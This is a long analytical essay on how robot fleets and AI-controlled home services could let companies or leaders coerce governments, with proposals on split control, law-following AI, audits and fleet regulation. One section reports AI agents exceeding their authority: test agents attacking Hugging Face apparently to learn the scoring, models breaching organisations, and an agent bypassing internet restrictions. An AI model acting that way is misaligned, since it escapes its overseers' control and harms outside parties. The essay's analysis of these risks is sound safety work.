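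Split control tries to prevent both outcomes. Its design has to account for both the power to start an operation and the power to stop one. Suppose the president, the head of the army, a judge and the leaders of the two largest parties each hold one key. If any single key is enough, each of them can use the army alone. If all five are necessary, any one of them can paralyse it, even during an invasion. If any three are enough, two holders acting together can neither start an operation nor block one. Under this last rule, the supplier could hold one of the keys without being able to coerce the country by withholding it, but it would have more power than the other holders if it also wrote the software that checked the keys.

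Davidson and colleagues propose something similar for large groups of robots, with more people having to approve larger changes in objectives and a court possibly able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, they would keep the ordinary chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups. If each officer controlled 50 robots, anyone who wanted to misuse all 100,000 would need about 2,000 officers to cooperate. This would preserve much of the protection that comes from soldiers being able to refuse orders, but an army might abandon the arrangement if an enemy's robots reacted faster than 2,000 officers could.

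Split control also fails if enough of the people who share it collude. A president and a dominant supplier might together have all the control they needed, and each would have something to offer the other.

### Do owners control their own systems?

All three arrangements assume that robots obey whoever controls their software. In 2026 several AI agents exceeded their authority, though they were computer programs rather than robots.

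The largest case began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

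Anthropic has had similar trouble. Three of its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

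The agents in the Hugging Face case overstepped their limits while pursuing a task, which is quite different from a soldier refusing to fire on a crowd, so nobody should count on such failures to stop a coup. But they are a problem for a company that wants to coerce a government. If it stops the machines in one city to put pressure on the government, it needs to be sure that the stoppage won't spread and that the machines will restart when the government gives in. A company that needed a victim's disclosure and several more days to trace an attack to its own agents could not honestly promise either. OpenAI did stop the September training run, though, so it still had some control.

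Unreliable robots might also encourage a coup if they seemed reliable. Davidson told Filan that a president who knew his robots were unreliable would be unwise to use them, but one who wrongly trusted them might attempt a coup. It could succeed, and he might later lose power to the robots.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace people who can refuse, one remedy is to design the systems to refuse too. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in sensitive government work should serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as constitutional and criminal law. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". Current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language, so programmers do not have to translate each law into computer code, which earlier writers often assumed would be necessary.

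*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent evaluation, explains that the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. The main legal change is that AI agents would have duties of their own, though O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would not give them any rights. They suggest that Congress could enforce the rule by refusing to fund government AI agents until tests showed that the agents followed the law.

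Punishment after the event might not work. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden wants to make an example of him and forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Without it, the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden for damages, which the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue it because it isn't a legal person. The staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and the state may have immunity, so he may have nobody to sue.

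A government could avoid the problem by not using AI agents, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is generally wise. The agents could improve public services, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise private AI. A government that did without them might also fall behind foreign rivals and then adopt them in a hurry.

It is uncertain whether AI systems can judge the law reliably enough. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion of this question by more than 40 scholars in Cambridge in August 2025. OpenAI's models earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, but several A+ grades in 2025. Exam results may not show how well a model would apply the law in practice, though. Laws differ between jurisdictions, and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their published opinions. A robot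 soldier might also have only seconds to decide, with no court to consult.

Even a good lawyer can't say what the law requires when the president, the legislature and the courts disagree. The robots' designers would have to decide in advance whether a robot should follow a law's wording or its purpose. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring AI systems to follow the law would interfere with the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. Davidson suggested to Filan that AI systems might follow their best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they acted in good faith. This would strengthen the court against the president, but somebody would still have to judge what counts as good faith.

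Existing law may also be a poor fit for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when people take them could be damaging when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a vast scale. Many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to software. Some preparations for a coup may also be legal, so Davidson and colleagues think governments may need a separate ban on creating secret loyalties.

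Filan raised the opposite worry, that machines might follow the law too faithfully. The United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a difficulty. If California tried to leave the United States today, people would have to choose sides, but the designers of an automated army would have already decided which side it took. A related problem is that leaders who dismantle checks on their power while in office often change the law as they go, so a machine that obeyed every valid law might help them enforce the new ones.

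The proposal has a more basic gap when the threat comes from companies. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on law-following agents only for the government's most coercive work. They take no firm position on private agents, because the police and civil courts can deal with people who misuse them. That is reasonable for ordinary companies, but not for a company with enough robots to defy the police and courts.

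### Audits, rival suppliers and a human reserve

An independent audit might find a secret loyalty before the army deploys a system. Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors access to the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and records of how the company made it. Developers could also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places, so others could check that nobody had altered it. Each update would need a new audit, which would be hard to do when a system needs urgent repairs in a war.

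Companies may refuse to give outsiders so much access, and outsiders may not understand what they find if the company's AI is far ahead of theirs. If only the leading company has the expertise, it has to audit itself, perhaps with AI systems that share the hidden loyalty. Audits are therefore much more useful when at least two companies are at a similar level.

Davidson told Filan that two companies could give most of this protection. Each could examine the other's systems, and one company's AI could control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Buying robots from ten manufacturers would achieve much less if they all used the same company's AI. Rival suppliers might still collude, and if an army needs both of them to operate, either could stop it. Davidson and colleagues also want people to have a simple remote off-switch that doesn't rely on an AI system's judgement. Whoever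 held the switch could stop a coup but could also disarm the country, so control of it would need to be shared too.

They would apply similar safeguards to civilian robots that a company could quickly turn into a military force. Otherwise, a government might divide control of its own 100,000 robots while one executive commanded ten million in warehouses and ports.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some would be hard for one person to remove, and that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity arises. This is plausible, but it is least reassuring in a crisis, when a leader can most easily argue that the safeguards cause dangerous delays.

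More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. If citizens rebelled, only the human army would respond, and its soldiers could still refuse to shoot, as soldiers did in Moscow. But if the government had cut the human army to a few thousand people to save money, their refusal would do little to stop anyone who controlled the robots and was willing to break the rule.

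## Robots and essential services in homes as hostages

A company whose machines worked inside people's homes could threaten the families living there. The government might then leave the company alone for fear of what would happen to those families, so the company might not need to defeat or corrupt an army.

There seems to be no full published version of this argument, although one may exist. Vermeer and colleagues come closest. They warn that hijacked humanoids might attack people at home, and that hostile states might use robots to stalk or threaten leaders and their families. But they don't consider a maker that bargains with its own government. The following steps are therefore a reconstruction:

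1. A company has robots or essential services in many homes and can control them from a distance.
2. Through them it can injure people, or deprive them of something they can't do without.
3. The government can't make most of the homes safe before the harm starts.
4. The government expects the harm to follow if it moves against the company.
5. It therefore holds back, even though its army could easily destroy the company's factories and data centres.

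A 1979 international convention defines hostage-taking as seizing or detaining someone and threatening to kill, injure or continue to detain them in order to make a third party do something. Most of the families in this argument could still leave the house or switch off the robot, so they would be hostages only in a looser sense.

### Attacking people and withdrawing services

A robot that can lift an old man out of the bath is strong enough to hurt him. The company controlling it might threaten to have its robots injure people or trap them in their homes. But to coerce the government, it has to tell ministers about the threat. If they tell the public, many families will turn off their robots or shut them in the garage within the hour. The company could order the robots to resist, but then it would already be attacking its customers.

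A threat to withdraw services doesn't have this weakness, because the company is threatening to switch the machines off. The company might stop food deliveries, driverless ambulances, home batteries or the robots that give people their medicine. Someone who relies on a machine for insulin may be in danger on the first day. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off electricity to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Not all of these people died because of the power cuts, but many died of cold.

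Withdrawing services usually harms people more slowly than an attack, so the government has some time to send food and generators. It is also easier to disguise, because a company could describe a stoppage as maintenance or a dispute over unpaid bills, and a court might need weeks to establish that this was false.

### What 1 per cent of homes would mean

The United States has about 130 million households. If a company had a capable robot in 1 per cent of them, it would have robots in 1.3 million homes, which house about 3.3 million people. These robots would be almost useless as an army, because they would be unarmed and so scattered that soldiers could deal with them one at a time.

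Having its robots scattered across 1.3 million homes would help the company threaten families, because the government could not secure every home quickly. Suppose it sent out 50,000 soldiers in teams of four, and each team secured one home an hour. They would need 104 hours, or more than four days without a break. Even if only one robot in a hundred obeyed an order to attack, people in 13,000 homes would be in danger. A government would have to take this threat seriously, even though 13,000 unarmed robots would pose little danger to an army.

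The company could also target the homes of ministers, judges and generals. This would pressure the decision-makers more directly, but a few hundred families can manage without robots, and guards can protect them. Vermeer and colleagues would ban even simple service robots from military command centres and the Oval Office, and it would be natural to add officials' homes.

No company has robots that could be used for coercion in anywhere near 1 per cent of homes, since household robots are still nearly all vacuum cleaners. The withdrawal of essential services could become a serious threat sooner, because power, deliveries and medical monitoring can depend on one company's software even where there are no humanoid robots.

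### When the government's own attack would do the harm

In the cases so far, the company has had to decide to hurt its customers. A human shield is instead in danger from the attacker, so it protects only against an attacker who values that person's life. *Human Shields* (2020), a history of the practice by Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini, describes how Prussian forces occupying France in 1870 made prominent local people ride on trains so that French fighters would not derail them.

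Families at home are usually far from the company's data centres, so the army could bomb a data centre without hitting them. But if their heating or medical care depended on the company's computers, the bombing would cut off those services. This makes the argument much more plausible, because the company wouldn't have to issue a threat and its executives wouldn't have to be willing to kill anyone. A company could also acquire a shield by accident, by selling a popular service that stops working when its servers do.

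The government could avoid the problem if it could capture the data centre and keep the service running, or if the machines could work without the service. Whether the machines can do that depends largely on how the maker designed them.

### What makers can already do from a distance

Manufacturers already have some remote control over machines they have sold. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. CNN reported, citing a local businessman, that some of it travelled about 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found they couldn't start it because someone had locked it remotely. A remote lock can therefore work across a front line, though the thieves seemed to be looking for experts who could bypass this one. The lock protected the owner from thieves, so this case isn't evidence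 that John Deere would use one against its customers.

The Norwegian bus test is closer to an essential service. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update the software and diagnose faults. This gave Yutong access to the system controlling the battery and power supply, so in theory it could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates this way.

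electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied that anyone could control its buses from China, and said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration. Denying remote steering doesn't contradict Ruter's main finding, because a company doesn't need to steer a bus to stop it. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also concluded that remote shutdown was technically possible, but found no evidence that it had ever happened.

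The capability is not limited to Chinese companies. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, told NBC News that any electric vehicle whose software is online can in principle be switched off remotely, according to Thubron (2025), in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*. Movia now plans to tighten its security, according to Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*.

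The evidence on robots comes mainly from security researchers. In September 2025 two of them disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of several Unitree four-legged and humanoid models. An infected robot could infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. *Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, described a flaw in Unitree's central management service that let the researchers take over any Unitree G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

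*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found further flaws in Unitree's G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms, and warned that an intruder could disable its collision detection. Laflamme tested the attack's spread from robot to robot on only two machines, and Unitree fixed the fault in its online service within about two months.

Outsiders need a flaw to carry out these attacks, but the maker can reach its own robots without one. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a G1 connects to servers in China within seconds of starting, reports on its condition every five minutes, and keeps a channel open for updates and commands. An ordinary maintenance system might look much the same, so the connection doesn't show that Unitree intends to harm anyone. The flaws may also result from careless programming.

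In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted cars whose communications or self-driving technology comes from China or Russia. Those countries may compel their companies to allow remote access to vehicles in the United States, according to BIS's *Connected Vehicles*. BIS acted on that possibility without waiting for evidence that either country intended to use such access. From 17 March 2026, importers and manufacturers had to comply with the software rules and declare that they had checked their suppliers (DLA Piper, 2026). BIS notes that the rule doesn't cover cars already on the road and leaves trucks and buses to a separate rule. The rule also doesn't limit an American company's control over its own cars.

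### Could the company carry out the threat?

Reaching 1.3 million machines at once is much harder than reaching one bus or robot. Some would be switched off or out of signal range, and others might be older models that needed different software. If the company reached them over several hours, other families would hear about the first attacks and unplug their robots. The government could also order telephone and internet companies to block the company's signals. The robots would then receive no new orders, but any service that depended on those signals would also stop.

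Withdrawing a service requires less coordination because a company can stop a central service for everyone at once, including customers who are asleep or out.

An attack would also need AI systems that would obey orders to hurt people. If the developer had trained its systems to refuse them, someone would have to undo that training without alarming the staff, many of whom might have the same robots at home. An AI system or an engineer would find it harder to recognise an unlawful stoppage of service than an attack, because companies suspend accounts every day.

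Even if the company could carry out its threat, it might have nothing to gain by doing so once the government had refused. The economist Reinhard Selten examined this problem in *A Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1977). Killing the hostage after the family has refused to pay gains the kidnapper nothing, so a rational kidnapper wouldn't do it. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper might kill in anger, and that this was more likely the less the family offered. The threat then works because the family can't rely on the kidnapper to be rational.

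A company that took families hostage through the machines in their homes would have more to lose than most kidnappers. Hostage-taking carries up to life imprisonment under US federal law. After the first injuries, customers everywhere would get rid of their machines, and the company would lose both its business and its means of threatening anyone. The government would also have less reason to hold back, since restraint would no longer be keeping those families safe.

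The company would also struggle to promise safety after the government complied. Its robots would still be in people's homes, and nobody could easily prove that they contained no hidden instructions. If their security was as poor as the G1's, the company also couldn't promise that nobody else would use them in an attack.

The executives would need a promise that they wouldn't be punished once they gave up control of the homes. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling considered a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim might win release by confessing to some shameful act, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. It is hard to imagine a government giving the executives a similar guarantee. An American president could pardon their federal crimes but not their crimes under state law. The executives might be afraid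 to give up the homes even after getting everything they had asked for. This suggests that holding homes hostage would work better for gaining lasting immunity than for gaining a single concession.

### Do governments give in to hostage-takers?

Many governments say they never negotiate with hostage-takers. The economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler argued in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988) that this pledge deters only people who believe it. A government that values the hostages enough will do better by breaking its word once the hostages are in danger, and a hostage-taker who foresees this won't be deterred. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit.

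Concessions can encourage more hostage-taking later. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Sandler estimated in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016) that successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. The estimate is based on the timing of kidnappings, so other causes may explain part of the increase. Far fewer companies would be able to threaten a million homes than there are potential kidnappers, but those companies would notice if one of them succeeded.

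Holding many hostages doesn't guarantee that a government will give way. In June 1995 Chechen fighters held more than 1,000 people in a hospital in the Russian town of Budyonnovsk. Russian forces tried to storm it and failed, and the government then agreed to a ceasefire and talks and let the fighters leave. In October 2002 another Chechen group seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. This time Russian forces pumped in a gas that made people unconscious and then attacked. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

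Bosnia is a closer parallel. In May 1995, after NATO air strikes on an ammunition depot, Bosnian Serb forces seized nearly 400 United Nations peacekeepers and chained some of them to likely targets. The air strikes stopped, and the Serbs released the peacekeepers over the next few weeks. The United Nations then moved its most exposed troops out of reach, and at the end of August NATO began a much larger bombing campaign.

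A government facing a threat to 1.3 million homes might well do the same, conceding something at first and then ending the company's power over the homes. The company would gain only a delay if this took weeks, but it might effectively gain immunity if the homes needed its machines for years.

### Protecting households

Most protections work better against one kind of threat than the other:

| Protection | Against attack by robots | Against withdrawal of services | Main cost |
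|---|---|---|---|
| Physical off switch | Strong, if people can reach it | None | A robot might drop the person it is carrying |
| Operation without the maker's servers | Strong, once the owner disconnects the robot | Strong for work the robot does itself | More expensive robots |
| Owner approval of updates | Blocks harmful new software | Blocks updates that disable the machine | Slower security repairs |
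| Limits on strength and speed | Strong | None | Less useful robots |

An off switch has to cut the power or motors directly, because a switch that only signals the software to stop would be useless if the software were the problem. It also has to be within reach of a frightened or disabled person. For robots carrying people, a brake that holds the joints still might be safer than a sudden loss of power.

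Vermeer and colleagues suggest restricting the grip and range of movement of robots that care for old people, and the speed of those that clean or garden. The drawback of limiting strength is clearest in care work, where a robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to lift someone who has fallen. More generally, they suggest giving a machine only the abilities its job requires. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid, but a household following this principle might need several specialised machines instead of one.

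A robot that works without its maker's servers needs more computing power on board, but Vermeer and colleagues want to limit that power so that a hijacker couldn't run advanced AI on it. The best compromise might be a robot that can do a few essential jobs offline, such as giving medicine and heating food, and needs a connection for everything else.

Disconnecting a machine works less well if it was built to be online. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that some Finnish bus operators have already cut their Yutong buses off from the internet. Doing so prevents remote diagnosis of faults and may affect repairs under warranty. Ruter found that it could instead delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus, because the Yutong bus has only one digital route to its critical systems. It warns that newer buses will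 be more integrated and harder to protect in this way.

Unlike a bus operator, a household can't hire people to inspect software. If owners had to approve each update, most would probably do so without reading anything, so an independent laboratory would need to check it first. Vermeer and colleagues would let robots receive updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent a sudden change during work, but it wouldn't help if the maker controlled the charging stations and had written the harmful update itself.

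Governments can also restrict which machines people buy. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and power inverters, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026). Népszava's *Az USA betiltotta az új kínai humanoid robotok és más fejlett technológiai* reports that the FCC feared foreign companies might switch off inverters, which many solar panels need, and hostile actors might control robots remotely. People may keep the robots they already own, and companies may keep selling models that were already approved, according to The Business Times' *The US ban on new Chinese robots could backfire*.

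At least 65 per cent of the value of a new robot model's components must now come from the United States, rising to 75 per cent by 2029. Founders of American robot companies say this is nearly impossible at present, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. The ban reduces the risk from foreign makers but could increase the risk from a domestic maker, because households would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

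None of these measures would restore deliveries or care that a company had stopped providing from outside the home. To replace those services, a government would need stocks of food and medicine, and people who could take over the work. Vermeer and colleagues warn that trained workers may be scarce after robots have replaced them. If one in 20 of the 1.3 million homes had someone who couldn't go a day without help, and a carer could visit ten homes a day, the government would need 6,500 carers on call. It would have to keep paying and training them even in years when they weren't needed.

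## Whether a government could prevent a private robot force

A company could match an army, or threaten a million homes, only if a government had let it acquire the machines. Part of the discussion under the essay *The benevolence of the butcher* is about whether governments would allow this. A user named dr_s posted the essay on the forum LessWrong in 2023 as an extended reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

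The commenter who compared AI companies to defence contractors also argued that governments have the right and the motive to stop anyone from building a private army. Another participant replied that an AI army "doesn't snitch" as human plotters might, so one person in full control of it could seize power before the FBI found out.

The first commenter agreed that robots would make coups easier, but thought a private army would still be hard to build unnoticed. If Elon Musk were building thousands of automated tanks for his own use, the commenter argued, the federal government would probably get involved even today, and it would look much more closely if defence officials thought the tanks could take over the country. The commenter asked whether the government would fail because officials didn't think of the possibility, didn't notice it happening, or lacked the political power to stop it.

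Nobody really answered. The other participant conceded that private military companies were a bad example, and worried more that generals or a head of state might misuse an army the government itself had automated. dr_s expected companies to get their way gradually, through lobbying and friendly regulation.

The commenter's questions are still a good guide to what prevention requires. A government has to notice the force, agree that it is a threat, have the legal authority to stop it, and act before it becomes too strong.

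### Who would inform on a robot army

The people who built a robot force might report a plot to the government, even though the robots would not. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would still take tens of thousands of people. Most of them would know nothing about a plot, but a few would see unusual orders, weapons tests or changes to the software.

Suppose each person who knows enough to be suspicious has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of n such people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and almost 100 per cent for 1,000. Automation helps plotters by making n smaller, and it would help most once robots could build other robots without human workers. Staff don't decide independently, though. If they all believe the company's explanation, or all share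 its politics, a thousand of them might keep quiet.

The AI systems might also inform on the company. The first commenter pointed out that reliable AI makes it easier to build an army that answers to one person, but also easier to make sure that AI follows the law. A law-following system might refuse to design the weapons, or alert an auditor. But the company would train its own systems, so a government could count on them to do this only if somebody independent had tested them.

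### What a government could see

A government could easily recognise automated tanks as weapons because they have no civilian use. Robot factories would be just as visible, since satellites can photograph them, local officials have to approve the buildings, roads and power lines, and the company would probably announce them to investors. But the government would have difficulty knowing what the robots were for.

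Advanced chips are relatively easy to track because few companies make them. A government could require sellers to report large orders, and could compare those orders with the number of robots the buyer says it has built. Older chips, which may be good enough for a simple drone, are much harder to track.

A robot fleet is harder to detect from its electricity use than a data centre. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts each, 100,000 robots would draw about 30 megawatts, spread across the warehouses and factories where they charge. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts at a single site.

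Weapons would probably be the clearest sign that a company was building a private robot force. A dealer who received an order for 100,000 rifles from a logistics company would have good reason to call the police. The company could avoid dealers by making its own guns and drones, but in the United States it would need a federal licence or permit to make or buy explosives. However, a company whose robots worked in mines might have an innocent reason to buy explosives by the tonne.

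It is much harder to tell what a civilian fleet could do in a war, because a robot that carries boxes looks the same whether or not its software also lets it fight. The company could train that software in simulation, which would leave little trace outside its own data centre. The first commenter similarly said that armies buying AI products find them much harder to verify than physical weapons.

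A company might still raise suspicion if it built far more robots than its customers need, or fitted them with radios that resist jamming. Robots that work without the company's servers are more ambiguous. They would keep working for households if the company withdrew its service, but they could also keep fighting after the army cut the cables to the company's data centres. An inspector would therefore need to see the update system and the company's records as well as the machines.

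### Agreeing that it is a threat

Another LessWrong post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*, is optimistic about this stage. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far beyond human ability.) The post argues that politicians may well miss the importance of advanced AI until too late, but that people in national security will not. The government would then need only "a couple of guys with guns" to tell a company that it wanted a say in the company's decisions. A company that moved abroad would meet another government's armed officials.

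This seems plausible for AI with obvious military uses. It is less convincing for a domestic company's warehouse robots, because American intelligence agencies mostly watch foreign countries, and the law limits what they may do at home.

A reader of the post objected that technology companies could sway elections by changing which news people see, and might discover the government's plans because officials use their messaging services. The author replied that this could apply to Google and Meta but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't control media. That distinction would matter less if officials used OpenAI's or Anthropic's AI to draft the plans.

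People can also agree on the facts and still do nothing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional future in which this happens. By 2029, privately owned robots run enough mines and factories to keep producing more robots, and people disagree about whether the companies could defend themselves by force. One political party supports the robotics companies and the other supports the traditional defence industry, so legislatures don't regulate the robotics companies. Only fairly authoritarian countries act, by effectively nationalising their robotics companies. Companies elsewhere use fear of those countries to seek permission to defend their own countries, and the legislatures can't decide on that either.

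Employees who trust the government gradually resign, while those who stay become more loyal to their company than to their country. The companies build more robots than the outside economy needs. Then one company destroys foreign spy drones near its site and, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. Its government sends in the police, the company responds with a cyberattack, and the army attacks the company. Similar fighting breaks out in other countries, and eventually a company releases a disease that kills most people.

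Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, and it is not evidence that any of its events are likely. It illustrates how a government might delay for years while the fleet grew openly. The resignations would make matters worse by removing the people most likely to warn the authorities.

Legislators might have other reasons to wait. If the company's machines already moved most of the country's freight, an inspection that stopped them for a week would do immediate harm, whereas the private army might never exist. The company could warn that limits on its fleet would let a foreign rival get ahead, and it might be right. Some officials might also want the company to have the robots. A president who hoped to use them against a hostile legislature could call the fleet a national asset and block an investigation.

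### What the law forbids

Existing US law would make it difficult to arm a robot fleet openly. Federal law bars almost all private buyers from owning machine guns made after May 1986, and requires owners to register grenades and missiles. It also forbids flying armed drones without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. However, the civil penalty for doing so is at most $25,000 per violation, a negligible sum for a company worth trillions of dollars.

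All 50 US states prohibit private paramilitary activity in some form, according to the Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection at Georgetown University. In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that required private groups to get the governor's licence before forming military companies or parading with weapons.

But legislators wrote these laws with human fighters in mind. The Illinois law applied to "any body of men whatever", which a group of robots is not. The federal crime of seditious conspiracy, which covers plots to overthrow the government or obstruct its laws by force, requires at least two people, so an executive who plotted only with AI systems might not be guilty of it. Other offences, such as rebellion, can apply to one person, but prosecutors may struggle to prove them before the robots have done anything.

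British law has a similar limitation. The Public Order Act 1936 bans associations that organise or equip their members to take over the work of the police or armed forces, but a robot would not obviously count as a member.

More importantly, none of these laws limits how many unarmed robots one company may control. A law written for robots could require a licence for any fleet above a certain size, give inspectors access to the fleet's update system and forbid the owner from arming the robots. It could also prohibit combat software in civilian machines, though this would be much harder to enforce. Such a law would be easier to pass before any company had a large fleet, because it would inconvenience no customers and put fewer jobs or dividends at risk.

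### Acting in time

Let d be the time between noticing a fleet and bringing it under control, and T the fleet's doubling time. To act before the fleet reaches a dangerous size, the government has to notice it when it is no larger than this fraction of that size:

2^(−d/T)

The table shows how large the fleet could be when the government noticed it:

| Time from noticing to control | Fleet doubles every year | Every 6 months | Every 2 months |
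|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 71% | 35% |
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 2 years | 25% | 6% | 0.02% |

If a fleet becomes dangerous at a million robots and the government needs two years to respond, it has to notice the fleet by the time it reaches 250,000 robots if the fleet doubles every year, or about 240 if it doubles every two months. Robots have never multiplied as quickly as in the second case. If the fleet doubled once a year, a government that already had inspectors and legal powers could wait until the fleet was quite large before acting.

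The calculation assumes that the government notices the company's plan before the fleet is built. If a million civilian robots are already at work, the government has only as long as it takes to arm them and change their software. Changing the software might take a day. Making and distributing a million weapons would take much longer, so a ban on arming robots would give the government more warning than a limit on combat software.

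Data centres and factories can't move, which also gives the government an advantage. Police with a warrant know where to find them and can enter. An electricity company can disconnect a data centre at its substation. Backup generators commonly have fuel for only a day or two, and the government can block the road to tankers bringing more. A company that generates its own power from gas still needs a pipeline. If the company used force to keep the police out, soldiers could surround the site, and aircraft could destroy its cooling equipment or power supply without hitting every building. Factories are vulnerable in the same ways and also need regular deliveries of parts.

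Shutting down a factory would not disable the robots that have already left it. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries, so that no single government could shut them all down. More governments could then act against the company, though some might prefer to protect it.

Cutting power to a data centre to stop a company's robots would also stop the hospitals, banks and ministries that used it. Their dependence on the data centre could be a more serious obstacle for a government than distance or armed guards. The disruption would be small while the company was small, but later it would depend on how long users took to switch to alternatives, as it would if the company stopped the machines itself. If essential services ran in separate data centres, officials could shut down a robot fleet without shutting down the hospitals.

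### Armed companies that governments allowed

Governments have often paid for private armed forces instead of preventing them. Singer (2005), in *Corporate Warriors*, describes an industry that offered logistics, troop training, armed convoy escorts and interrogations. *Distancing Acts* puts the number of "corporate soldiers" during the Iraq war at 48,000 or more. One of them said that people called his team and others private armies, and "that's basically what we are". These companies needed government contracts and human employees, and they did not turn against the US government. But a robot force could also begin with a government contract to guard bases or convoys, and it would then not need to be secret.

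The English East India Company is the largest example of a company with an army. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a charter in 1600 to trade with Asia, and in 1661 Charles II allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By 1803 it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

Parliament began to regulate the company seriously only when the company ran short of money. In 1773 the company needed a government loan of £1.4 million, and Parliament imposed new controls on its rule in India. Ten years later the politician Charles James Fox proposed to transfer the company's powers to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill. King George III, who wanted to be rid of Fox's government, let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House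 of Lords rejected it and the king dismissed the government. A milder law in 1784 set up a government board to supervise the company's political decisions.

Parliament later took away the company's trading rights, but left it in charge of an army until the rebellion of 1857, which began among the company's Indian soldiers. In 1858, 85 years after the first serious regulation, the British government took over the company's territory and troops. By then the company had conquered most of India.

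So a state can regain control of a very large private army, but it may wait a long time while the army is profitable and fights only foreigners. The defeat of Fox's bill also shows how a company can gain from a quarrel inside the government. However, the East India Company's directors and shareholders lived in Britain under British law, while its soldiers were months away by sea. The company depended on Parliament to renew its charter and never marched on London. A robot company might have its fleet in the same cities as the government, and its robots might be less likely than the Indian soldiers to rebel against their employer.

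The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned on the state that employed it. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Russian law forbids mercenary activity, so the authorities had ample legal grounds to close Wagner, but they chose to use it. President Putin said in July 2023 that Wagner did not exist legally, two weeks after acknowledging that the state had paid for it in full, including about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in the previous year.

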